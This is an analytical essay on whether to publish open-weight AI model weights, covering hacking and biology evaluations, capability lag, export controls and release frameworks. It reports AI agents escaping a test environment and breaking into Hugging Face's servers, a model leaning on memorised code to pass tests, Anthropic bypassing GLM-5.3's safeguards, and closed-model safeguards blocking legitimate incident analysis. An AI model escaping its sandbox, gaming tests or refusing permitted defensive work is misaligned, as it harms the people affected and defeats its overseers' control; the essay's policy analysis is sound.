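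In the table, both sides have the same tools, but Glasswing shows why unequal access can help. If attackers find 10% of 100 flaws and defenders with a better model find 50%, the attackers are left with five usable flaws, compared with nine when both sides find 10%. Glasswing's benefit came from AI itself and from selective access to it, without any release of weights.

### When publication helps defenders

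Wide access spreads knowledge to both attackers and defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when spreading knowledge reduces misuse. They wrote after OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear of misuse. Researchers who favoured publication often borrowed an argument from computer security, where making a flaw public usually gets it fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure works for software for reasons that may not hold in other fields.

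The first is that a fix exists. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete solution was to give up the master-key system. There is hardly any defence against nuclear weapons to improve, and learning how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help a country build better bunkers.

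A fix also has to reach the people who need it. A company can repair its website for every visitor at once, but somebody has to visit each building to change the locks. Habits may be even harder to change. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. A detector might catch some of these calls, but it would have to monitor everyone's conversations. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. The mail filters that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are less affected by this problem because they do not have to recognise AI-written text.

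The effect of publication also depends on who would have found the weakness anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Publishing a model's weights widens this zone to include people who could not have paid to train the model. This may help both a small-time criminal and a volunteer who maintains a little-known program, but it adds less for a state or a large technology company, which may already have a similar model.

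They reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same research. A researcher should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Like the cumulative view of marginal risk, this prevents every developer from using the next one as an excuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing a significant fraction of AI research would make misuse worse, mostly because so much of it involves imitating people. A model that finds software flaws does better by their criteria, because software is comparatively easy to repair. But before publishing a flaw, a security researcher usually warns the software's maker and allows about a month for a repair. Once a model's weights are public, its users can find flaws in thousands of programs whose makers have had no warning.

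### Patches and vaccines

A software company can send a finished fix to every connected computer within days, but many computers stay exposed for months or years. A small firm may have nobody to install updates, and a hospital may be unable to switch off a machine that patients depend on. So a model that is better at finding flaws may help the people who write software while making some of the people who use that software less safe.

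In biology, defences are slow to develop. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model would let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example, in an argument published by Anthropic, is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Vaccines for some viruses take much longer, and there is still none against HIV. Meanwhile, if 100 people were infected and cases doubled every week unchecked, there would be about 100 million cases after twenty weeks.

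Better models for defenders might not close this gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker model. Cyber defence is different because a stronger model can find the flaw before the attacker does.

Attackers in biology still need a laboratory, and a society can install air filters and control DNA sales before anyone knows which disease is coming. These defences lower the risk from releasing a model with knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, but none of them depends on the public having that model. Strong general defences are therefore a reason to worry less about publishing such a model, but they are not a benefit of publishing it.

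The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report leaves open the wider question of how to steer the balance towards safety.

### Tests of hacking ability

In 2026, several organisations measured how well models can attack computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses short tasks that each require a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The strongest open-weight model it had tested by July was GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation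 (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 and weaker than newer closed models.

Long attacks are harder than isolated tasks because one failed step can stop everything that follows. Closed models were quickly getting better at long attacks. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two cyber ranges in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten, as Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). No model had completed the second range before.

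Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, has open weights and showed similar ability on at least some tests. Fasano and colleagues carried out Anthropic's evaluation and published the results on 29 September. In one benchmark, models try to turn known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into complete working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). If the attempts were independent, chance would often produce a difference of this size. All the tests took place on isolated systems.

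In another test, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed browser flaw and a second known flaw. The model combined the two into a working attack for $20.40, using eight hours of computer time and 20 minutes of human attention. When a company announces a flaw, attackers learn about it too, but skilled people used to need time to build an attack from the announcement. If a cheap model can do it overnight, it becomes dangerous for an owner to install the fix even a few days late.

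Anthropic's second benchmark used 100 randomly selected tasks that required taking complete control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded at four and Mythos at six. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded at none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. Still, K3 came close to the best closed models at office work, so a model can apparently be very useful without being good at this kind of attack. This gives some support to people who want to withhold only the dangerous abilities.

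Anthropic has a commercial interest, so its results need independent checks. CAISI had already published an assessment on 17 September, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, though behind the leading American systems. In October, the security research company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical.

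Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about such scores. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws it had planted in open-source programs, code that the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, as Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports. A model that has memorized the original program can detect what was changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was there from the start. In some of these runs, the memorized code only confirmed what the model had already worked out, so not all of these successes were false. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code as well.

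Anthropic also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of its attempts, while the same methods failed against its own Claude models. This matters mostly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosted service, since anyone who runs their own copy can remove the safeguards. Tom's Hardware points out that the full model needs so much computing power that many amateurs would be unable to run it. The $20.40 attack used the smaller model, though, and that figure is based on Z.AI's ordinary prices for paid access.

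Together, these tests are good evidence that a model anyone can download can now do serious hacking work on its own. They are much weaker evidence about whether such models help attackers or defenders more, because they measured only attack. Nobody gave the same model to defenders and counted how many break-ins they prevented. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders secure their systems.

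The extra danger also depends on what attackers could do already. Researchers can find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and one security company, Aisle, claims that its own AI system beats Mythos on several tests. Aisle has a product to sell, but if its claim is true, withholding a few leading models reduces the danger less than it seems to. It would still hinder attackers without the skill or money to build such a system, who are the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

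### The Hugging Face investigation

In the best-known case of open models helping defenders, the attack came from a closed model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face wanted to use advanced models to analyze the attack. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, safeguards on closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

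This is direct evidence for one of the letter's main arguments. Investigating an attack can look like preparing one, so a closed model with strict safeguards may refuse to help a defender when help is most urgent. A defender who already has an open model doesn't need anyone's permission to use it. Withholding weights would not have prevented the break-in, since nobody outside OpenAI had released the agents that carried it out.

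How far the case supports open weights depends on why Hugging Face needed them. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face used open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. A closed developer could solve this by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic does through Glasswing. Hugging Face is well known and would probably qualify, but a small clinic or a volunteer programmer might not, or might not think of applying until after a break-in.

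The open models also helped investigate an attack after it happened, rather than prevent one. The models Hugging Face could use were already public and did not have to be the most dangerous ones anyone could build. The case is therefore compatible with withholding only models above some level of hacking ability, provided that open models below that level remain good enough for defenders. Defenders will need better models as attackers get better ones.

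*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds a reason to expect attackers to use new models first. An attacker can try an unreliable tool many times and needs only one success, whereas a defender cannot trust an important system to a tool that sometimes breaks it. If a model works one time in ten, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success, but a power company would not install software fixes that worked that rarely. Greater reliability would help defenders more than attackers, so this disadvantage may shrink as models improve.

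### Studies of help with biology

In biology, researchers have had to test whether AI helps people do practical laboratory work without letting anyone make something dangerous. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

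With two groups of about equal size, these percentages correspond to only about four and five people, so one person's result could have reversed the order. The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If AI had really doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on individual tasks, where there were more successes to compare. AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely. These effects could compound over a longer piece of work. If the same multiplier applied to each of three independent steps, and success rates were low enough to allow it, the chance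 of completing all three would change by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. At the ends of the interval, the factor would be about 0.4 or 18. The completion rates show no sign of such a gain, but there were too few completions to rule one out.

In August 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find the worst case by training the model further to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas, as an attacker might after a release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release might add something to the biological capabilities already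 available, and released the model.

Models of roughly the same generation could answer questions almost as well as experts, yet novices who used such models did not complete the laboratory work noticeably more often. These results are compatible because a beginner who knows the answer can still lack steady hands or fail to recognise a contaminated sample. A high score on a written test is therefore not proof that a model lets amateurs make weapons. The evidence is less reassuring about people who already have laboratory skills and lack only a particular piece of knowledge.

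Newer evidence, though not from trials, gives more reason for concern about such people. In February 2026, Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. This does not show that the model would help them. By June, GLM-5.2 had reached about the same level as Opus 4.6 in hacking tests, but those tests do not show whether it matched Opus 4.6 in biology.

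Anthropic later disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned the accounts and reported them. These cases show that some people try this, and that a developer can sometimes catch them if it can see their requests. The developer of a downloaded model can't see them. It is unclear from these attempts how much Claude helped or whether anyone came close to succeeding.

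### People, models and periods that the studies leave out

All the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were novices, so it leaves out the people who may matter most. One trained biologist among a very large number of harmless users could cause a catastrophe. Researchers could give trained biologists the same kind of harmless task, but they cannot recruit people who want to cause a pandemic, or give a small group the years that a determined sect might spend. The hacking tests have a similar gap, because they measure what a model does largely by itself, and an expert using the model may achieve considerably more.

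The results also go out of date. The trial's models were about a year old by the time Z.AI released GLM-5.2, and people can also improve a published model after it has been tested. The computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Still, if a strong team tries hard to make a model produce a serious attack and fails, an amateur probably will not manage it soon.

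The balance between attackers and defenders may change over time, which is the greatest difficulty for a long-run judgement. Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern implies that a technology could help attackers for its first few years and defenders for decades afterwards. Suppose a release causes 5 units of extra damage a year for two years, then prevents 1 unit a year for the next twenty. A study at the end of the second year would show a loss of 10 units, but the release would bring a net gain of 10 over the whole period. Software could plausibly follow this pattern, because the damage from most attacks can be repaired. But the later gains might never come if the first two years could include an engineered pandemic that ended civilisation.

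### Observations that would change the answer

GLM-5.3 will be an informative case for cyberattacks, because its weights are public and it comes close on some tests to a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. If wide access favours attackers, serious break-ins should rise over the following year or two, especially among organisations that install fixes slowly, and groups with little skill should start carrying out attacks that once needed experts. A clear rise would be hard to reconcile with the industry letter's view. Comparing slow organisations with similar ones that install fixes quickly would help, since both would face the same attackers.

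The opposite result would count against Amodei's view, at least for software. Defenders would find and repair more flaws before anyone exploited them, owners would install fixes sooner, and losses would stay level or fall even though attackers had the model. The measure would need to be repaired computers, because the 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing found remain exploitable until programmers write fixes and owners install them. If only large companies became safer, the letter's claim would hold only for them.

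Any such comparison will be imperfect. Attackers may also use closed or stolen models, investigators often can't tell which model someone used, and companies may report more break-ins because they have become better at detecting them. To show that publishing the weights made the difference, investigators would need cases in which the attacker or the defender could not have done the same with a closed service.

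Waiting to see what happens is a much worse way to learn in biology, so larger trials with current models would be the most useful evidence. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. It should include trained biologists as well as novices. If AI didn't appreciably help either the biologists or the novices, and the interval was narrow, it would be hard to justify withholding a similar model because of its biological abilities. If AI produced a large and consistent gain in completing the whole task, publication would be hard to defend unless better protection was already in place. Faster countermeasures would also matter. If manufacturers could deliver a working vaccine within weeks of a new disease appearing, biology would be more like software, and the same gain for attackers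 would be less alarming.

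## Whether the spread of capabilities can be prevented, delayed or made safer

If a new capability helps attackers before it helps defenders, defenders benefit from anything that keeps it from attackers in the meantime. Sceptics reply that the capability will spread anyway, so holding back a model only delays it. The strength of this reply depends on how long a developer can delay the spread and what people could do with that time. Sceptics also assume that nobody can stop the spread, which is less certain than it sounds.

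### How far open-weight models lag behind

The lag is the time from when a capability first appears in a leading closed model to when it appears in an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many benchmarks into one index, then looks up when a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. It estimates that the lag has been about four months since January 2026. Earlier estimates were longer. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 report in which Epoch found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites a later figure of six months to a year.

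The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The gap can vary this much for a single model, depending on the task. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, while on long simulated attacks it matched those released seven months before it.

Some sources measure the gap in performance instead of months. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put open models about 15% behind closed ones. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, report that Kimi K3 scored 57 on a widely used index in July 2026, three points below the best closed American model. A three-point gap is a lag of three months if the best closed models gain one point a month, or six months if they gain half a point.

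All these estimates of the lag may be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on published benchmarks, and GLM-5.3 got some of its answers in one hacking test from code it had memorised. Closed developers also have their models for some time before announcing them. But outsiders keep improving an open model after its release, so the lag measured on release day may be too high an estimate a few months later.

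R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which opposes restrictions on open models, asks whether restricting access to one company's model controls a capability or only who can get it easily. Its test case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. In August, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos at building attacks on a browser. By that measure, Anthropic's restraint kept the capability from the public for about four months. Few outsiders could have collected Mythos's outputs, so Z.AI probably did not need to distil that model to catch up. But GLM-5.3 was behind the leading American systems in US government tests, so the lag for the most demanding attacks is longer than four months.

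### Why the same capability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of better chips and training methods. The access effect is that any given level of performance costs less to reach, so more organisations can afford it. The performance effect is that the richest developers can build something better for the money they were already spending. The leaders therefore usually discover a new capability first, and others reach it as the cost falls.

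Suppose it costs $500 million to train a model with some dangerous ability, and the cost halves every year. After four years it is about $31 million, which many companies could afford. After ten years it is less than $500,000. The capability can spread this way without anyone publishing or stealing anything.

Running a model is getting easier too. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that more than thirty laptops due in autumn 2026 can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is about that size, and in 2025 it almost matched the company's best closed model on a test of laboratory knowledge. Kimi K3 is more than twenty times larger, so it still needs a server.

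Falling costs make it likely that a capability will spread eventually, but they do not determine when. The lag is four months because a few companies with very large budgets have chosen to publish their best models. If all of them stopped, the public would have to wait until a poorer organisation could afford to train an equivalent model and was willing to publish it. In the example, an organisation with $30 million to spend could afford this after about four years. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship model and Meta has moved to a closed one, so the lag could grow even while costs keep falling.

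### What people can do with a few months

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, calls the period before a frontier capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She doubts that governments can keep AI capabilities from spreading for long without intrusive controls, so she wants them to use the buffer to prepare. She accepts the sceptics' claim that withholding only delays the spread, but considers the delay valuable. Her proposal also adds a rough timetable to the resilience position, since defenders have roughly as long as the lag lasts.

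In four months, software companies can search their own code with the new model, write fixes and send them out. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. Getting owners to install the fixes is slower. The table shows the share of computers still exposed after a fix comes out, for three imaginary groups of owners.

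| Time since the fix came out | Half of the remaining computers updated every month | Half updated every three months | Half updated every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6% | 40% | 79% |
| 7 months | 1% | 20% | 67% |
| 12 months | under 0.1% | 6% | 50% |

Another three months of delay halves the middle group's exposure but does little for the slowest owners, who would benefit more from money and technical help than from a longer delay.

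A few months is usually too little time to build a biological defence from nothing. The first Covid-19 vaccines came into use in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and it relied on existing factories and years of research into related viruses. Building a new vaccine plant can take several years, as can fitting air filters in a country's schools and hospitals.

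Preparation has to start before the dangerous capability appears. Suppose a defence takes 36 months to build, and open models follow closed ones after four months. If the government starts when a closed model first shows the capability, the public is exposed for 32 months. If it starts two years earlier, the exposure is 8 months, and withholding the weights for another six months would cut that to 2, removing three quarters of the remaining exposure. If the government never builds the defence, the same delay only postpones the danger by six months.

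A buffer also helps only if someone notices that it has begun. If a closed model's tests miss the ability, or its developer keeps the result secret, defenders may first learn about it from an attack. Testing closed models is therefore worthwhile even if every capability eventually becomes public, because defenders can learn from the results what to prepare for.

### Controls on chips and distillation

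Governments that want a longer lag have to act before anyone publishes the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The earliest is the supply of advanced chips. Limits on chips constrain developers who need tens of thousands of them to train a leading model, but hardly affect someone who downloads the published weights.

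American chip controls have left Chinese developers with much less computing power. As of 20 October 2026, the largest Chinese models had taken roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to ChinaTalk. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that OpenAI used around 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra, about five times as many. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says leading Chinese founders think the shortage leaves their country roughly two years behind the United States. Yet K3 came within three points of the best closed model. Efficient designs and distillation may have made up much of the difference, or benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is. A short lag does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese developers might have caught up completely without them.

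Chip controls can also encourage the open release of models, which people worried about misuse would like to limit. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains that the controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models for weaker hardware. Publishing those models lets outside developers help improve them. An American rule of January 2025 created a different incentive by placing the weights of advanced models trained on US-controlled hardware under export control unless the developer made them public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this would lead some countries to favour open models. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

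Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because people worldwide now contribute to open models. This limit matters less if the aim is only to buy time. Chip controls might also slow the development of a model that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. Tests before public release could not stop such a model, which Anthropic argues may be the most dangerous of all.

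Controls on distillation work at a later stage. A closed developer can look for customers who collect outputs on a large scale and close their accounts, and a government can impose penalties. These measures affect developers who depend on someone else's model, but not those who do their own research, and they can't recover outputs already collected. Distillation is also hard to prove. GZERO Media reports that Moonshot denied the Trump administration's accusation of distillation, and that several researchers doubted it was technically plausible.

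The signatories of the July industry letter asked officials not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. According to CEPA, they wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for misappropriation instead of broad limits on a method that every major laboratory uses. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that chip controls, compulsory tests and a crackdown on distillation all favour companies that already own the computing power. This is a real drawback, since small developers and universities also learn from the outputs of stronger models. A rule aimed at very large collections of outputs from the few most capable models would spare most of them. Such a rule could lengthen the lag, but nobody has measured how much catching up depends on distillation.

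### Licences, tests and limits on hosting

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam recounts that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it, according to Lawfare. The next day, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as available without borders. The order affected Anthropic's customers immediately because Anthropic could switch off its service, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. It also gave foreign businesses a reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off. The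 department later reversed its decision on Fable 5.

Compulsory tests before release would apply to developers in the countries that required them, so American tests would not by themselves stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China. Compulsory tests also need a rule about what happens when a model fails. British and American official bodies have described restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* finds that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

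The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests an incentive instead. American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent evaluation of its risks. This would give users a steadier supply of open models, but it would bind only the companies that chose to accept the protection.

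Once the weights are public, governments can still regulate the companies that run the model for others, but such rules can miss people who run it themselves. Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app, Italy's regulator stopped the company from processing Italians' data, and Australia barred the app from official devices. All three authorities acted because the app sends data to China. The Atlantic Council points out that an open model running on the user's own hardware sends no data elsewhere.

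Limits on hosting prevent misuse of large models better than misuse of small ones. Most people have to rent access to a model as big as K3, and the company that runs it can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and refuse to offer a model that has failed a test. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the businesses that run models as the main points of control left after release. These controls would hinder opportunists, who in Commey's model gain the most from a release, but not a group with its own servers. The controls will weaken as cheaper hardware becomes able to run better models.

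A platform such as Hugging Face can also remove a dangerous model from its site, though the existing copies remain. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on how people may use a model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. A licence can do little by itself. *Beyond the Binary* cites the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

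### China's proposed licences

China's government may now have the most influence over the lag, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on overseas access. The strictest option was to bar public release. In August, Cheung and Wang described an emerging three-level system. Developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to restrict the most sensitive models to use inside China.

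China's draft export controls of 16 October follow this pattern fairly closely. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from CNAS, described them as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Exporting the weights of leading models would require a licence. Some technologies would be banned from export outright, including AI that writes malicious code and evades detection above set thresholds, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists both groups and notes that the scope of the rules is unsettled. The ministry's stated reasons include preventing misuse by non-state groups and keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times.

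The thresholds for a licence are poor measures of danger. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, and only four had at least two trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. Z.AI's models are all below the limit, including GLM-5.3, which has the best hacking results of any open-weight model tested so far. GLM-5.3 would need a licence only if it met another test, such as a place in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk points out that the top ten can include a ranking by how often people use a model, so a popular but weak model could need a licence. The ban on attack tools addresses the danger more directly, but its effect depends on where the ministry sets the thresholds and who does the testing.

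The lag also depends heavily on how freely the ministry grants licences. The draft offers a streamlined "automatic licence" for some exports of open-source AI, and Colville asks whether this will only add paperwork or become a new way to control China's open models. The lag will stay about the same if officials approve nearly everything, but refusing licences for the best models could lengthen it much more than any American rule has.

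In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal, but a temporary rule has required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies since October. ChinaTalk thinks the ministry is using the rule to collect information before making a final decision. Registration doesn't make a published model harder to download, though the paperwork could make a company hesitate to publish one.

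These rules count against the claim that every capability will quickly reach everyone. A government can delay the spread abroad if it controls the few companies able and willing to publish their models. But foreigners would be relying on how Beijing sees its own interests, and that could change. People in China could still use the restricted models, and a model that enough people there can download would probably leak.

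### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers have also tried to make open-weight models safer without withholding them. Fine-tuning can remove the usual safeguards, and Tse and colleagues report that removing them increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Larger models therefore need safeguards that are harder to remove.

The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards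 added after training, and the filtering did not make them noticeably worse at unrelated tasks.

It is unclear from these results how well filtering would work on frontier models. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment, and a larger model may infer more from the harmless material that remains. Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so a developer who misses something can't cheaply fix it. Tse and colleagues warn that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities.

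A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and may, for example, help a user interpret a technical paper. Filtering therefore protects less well against experts than against people who wouldn't know which paper to look for. It also hinders legitimate researchers, such as vaccine designers, who may need some of the knowledge that the developer removed.

The method probably suits biology better than hacking. Much of the most dangerous biological knowledge is in specialised texts that a model rarely needs for other work. But hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming, so removing everything useful to an attacker would make the model a worse programmer. How long Tencent's and Moonshot's reductions in hacking ability last will depend partly on whether the companies left the skills out or only trained the models to suppress them.

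Tamper-resistant training tries to make a finished model's safeguards very hard to remove, ideally as hard as training the model again. According to Tse and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues consider this promising but hard to do reliably. Researchers have broken some of the best methods with very little further training, and in several cases the methods had hidden the dangerous knowledge rather than erased it. Tests can also mislead, because a safeguard that survives the attacks its developers thought of may fail against a slightly different one. For now, tamper-resistant training is not a sufficient reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without it.

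A developer could also build a model from separable parts. During training, it would direct a chosen kind of knowledge, such as advanced virology, into its own module. The developer could then publish the model without that module and offer the complete version to approved laboratories through a closed service. This would solve the main problem with filtering, because the vaccine designer would still have a working tool. But researchers have shown the method only at small scale. The developer would also have to keep the withheld knowledge from leaking into the rest of the model and protect the module from theft.

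*Beyond the Binary* also mentions encrypting a model's parameters so that only people with a key can modify it, but describes this work as being at an early stage. A safeguard that an expert can defeat stops casual misuse only until one expert publishes an altered copy. Omitting the knowledge is more robust because even an expert has to start with a model that lacks it.

### Release frameworks and their thresholds

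Since no safeguard is reliable enough on its own, developers need a way to decide which models to publish. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. Most models would stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as they now apply for sensitive medical records from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

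The proposal leaves the thresholds to the government-backed AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biology. It notes that these institutes have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on the most advanced models, while Singapore's appears to focus more on particular applications. If the institutes set different thresholds, a developer can publish under the most permissive ones, and the file will still reach the other countries.

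Tse and colleagues' framework of November 2026 gives developers a more detailed procedure. Developers estimate the danger from where the model might be used, who might misuse it, and how capable a skilled team could make it through further training. They then compare this danger with society's ability to withstand the harm. A model in the green zone can be released in full. One in the yellow zone needs extra safeguards and a restricted or staged release. In the red zone, the developer suspends publication.

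Under this framework, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't control what happens after release. The threshold can also rise over time. If owners patched their software faster, a model that was too dangerous to publish in 2026 might be safe enough in 2028. This applies the idea of an adaptation buffer to a single release.

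But the framework has no numerical threshold for when the danger exceeds society's ability to cope. Developers have to make an overall judgement, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. That judgement also depends on the resilience of the society that receives the model. A published file reaches every society, including those with the weakest hospitals and the oldest software, and the framework does not specify which society's resilience to use.

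The developer makes this judgement about its own product, often under pressure from competitors. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice because Z.AI let security partners examine it before releasing the weights. Anthropic's worrying test results for the model came out more than a month later. Z.AI may have had good reasons to consider the release acceptable, but outsiders can't check because the framework has no stated limit. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can't suspend it and has to rely on platforms and defenders. The framework also leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model and causes harm.

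Both proposals face a problem with the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* would open a model only on credible evidence that people can manage its risks, while the guest essay in AI Frontiers would restrict one only on evidence of unacceptable danger. Tests can't prove that a model is safe, so the first standard would block every capable model if it demanded proof. The second would allow the release of any model whose dangers the tests missed.

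A developer could state in advance which test result would stop a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* offers a way to define the attacker for such a test by skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, a company could promise not to publish a model if five experienced security engineers with $100,000 and three months could use it to break into a well-defended test network that they could not break into without it. Outsiders could dispute the choice of attacker before the test and check the result afterwards.
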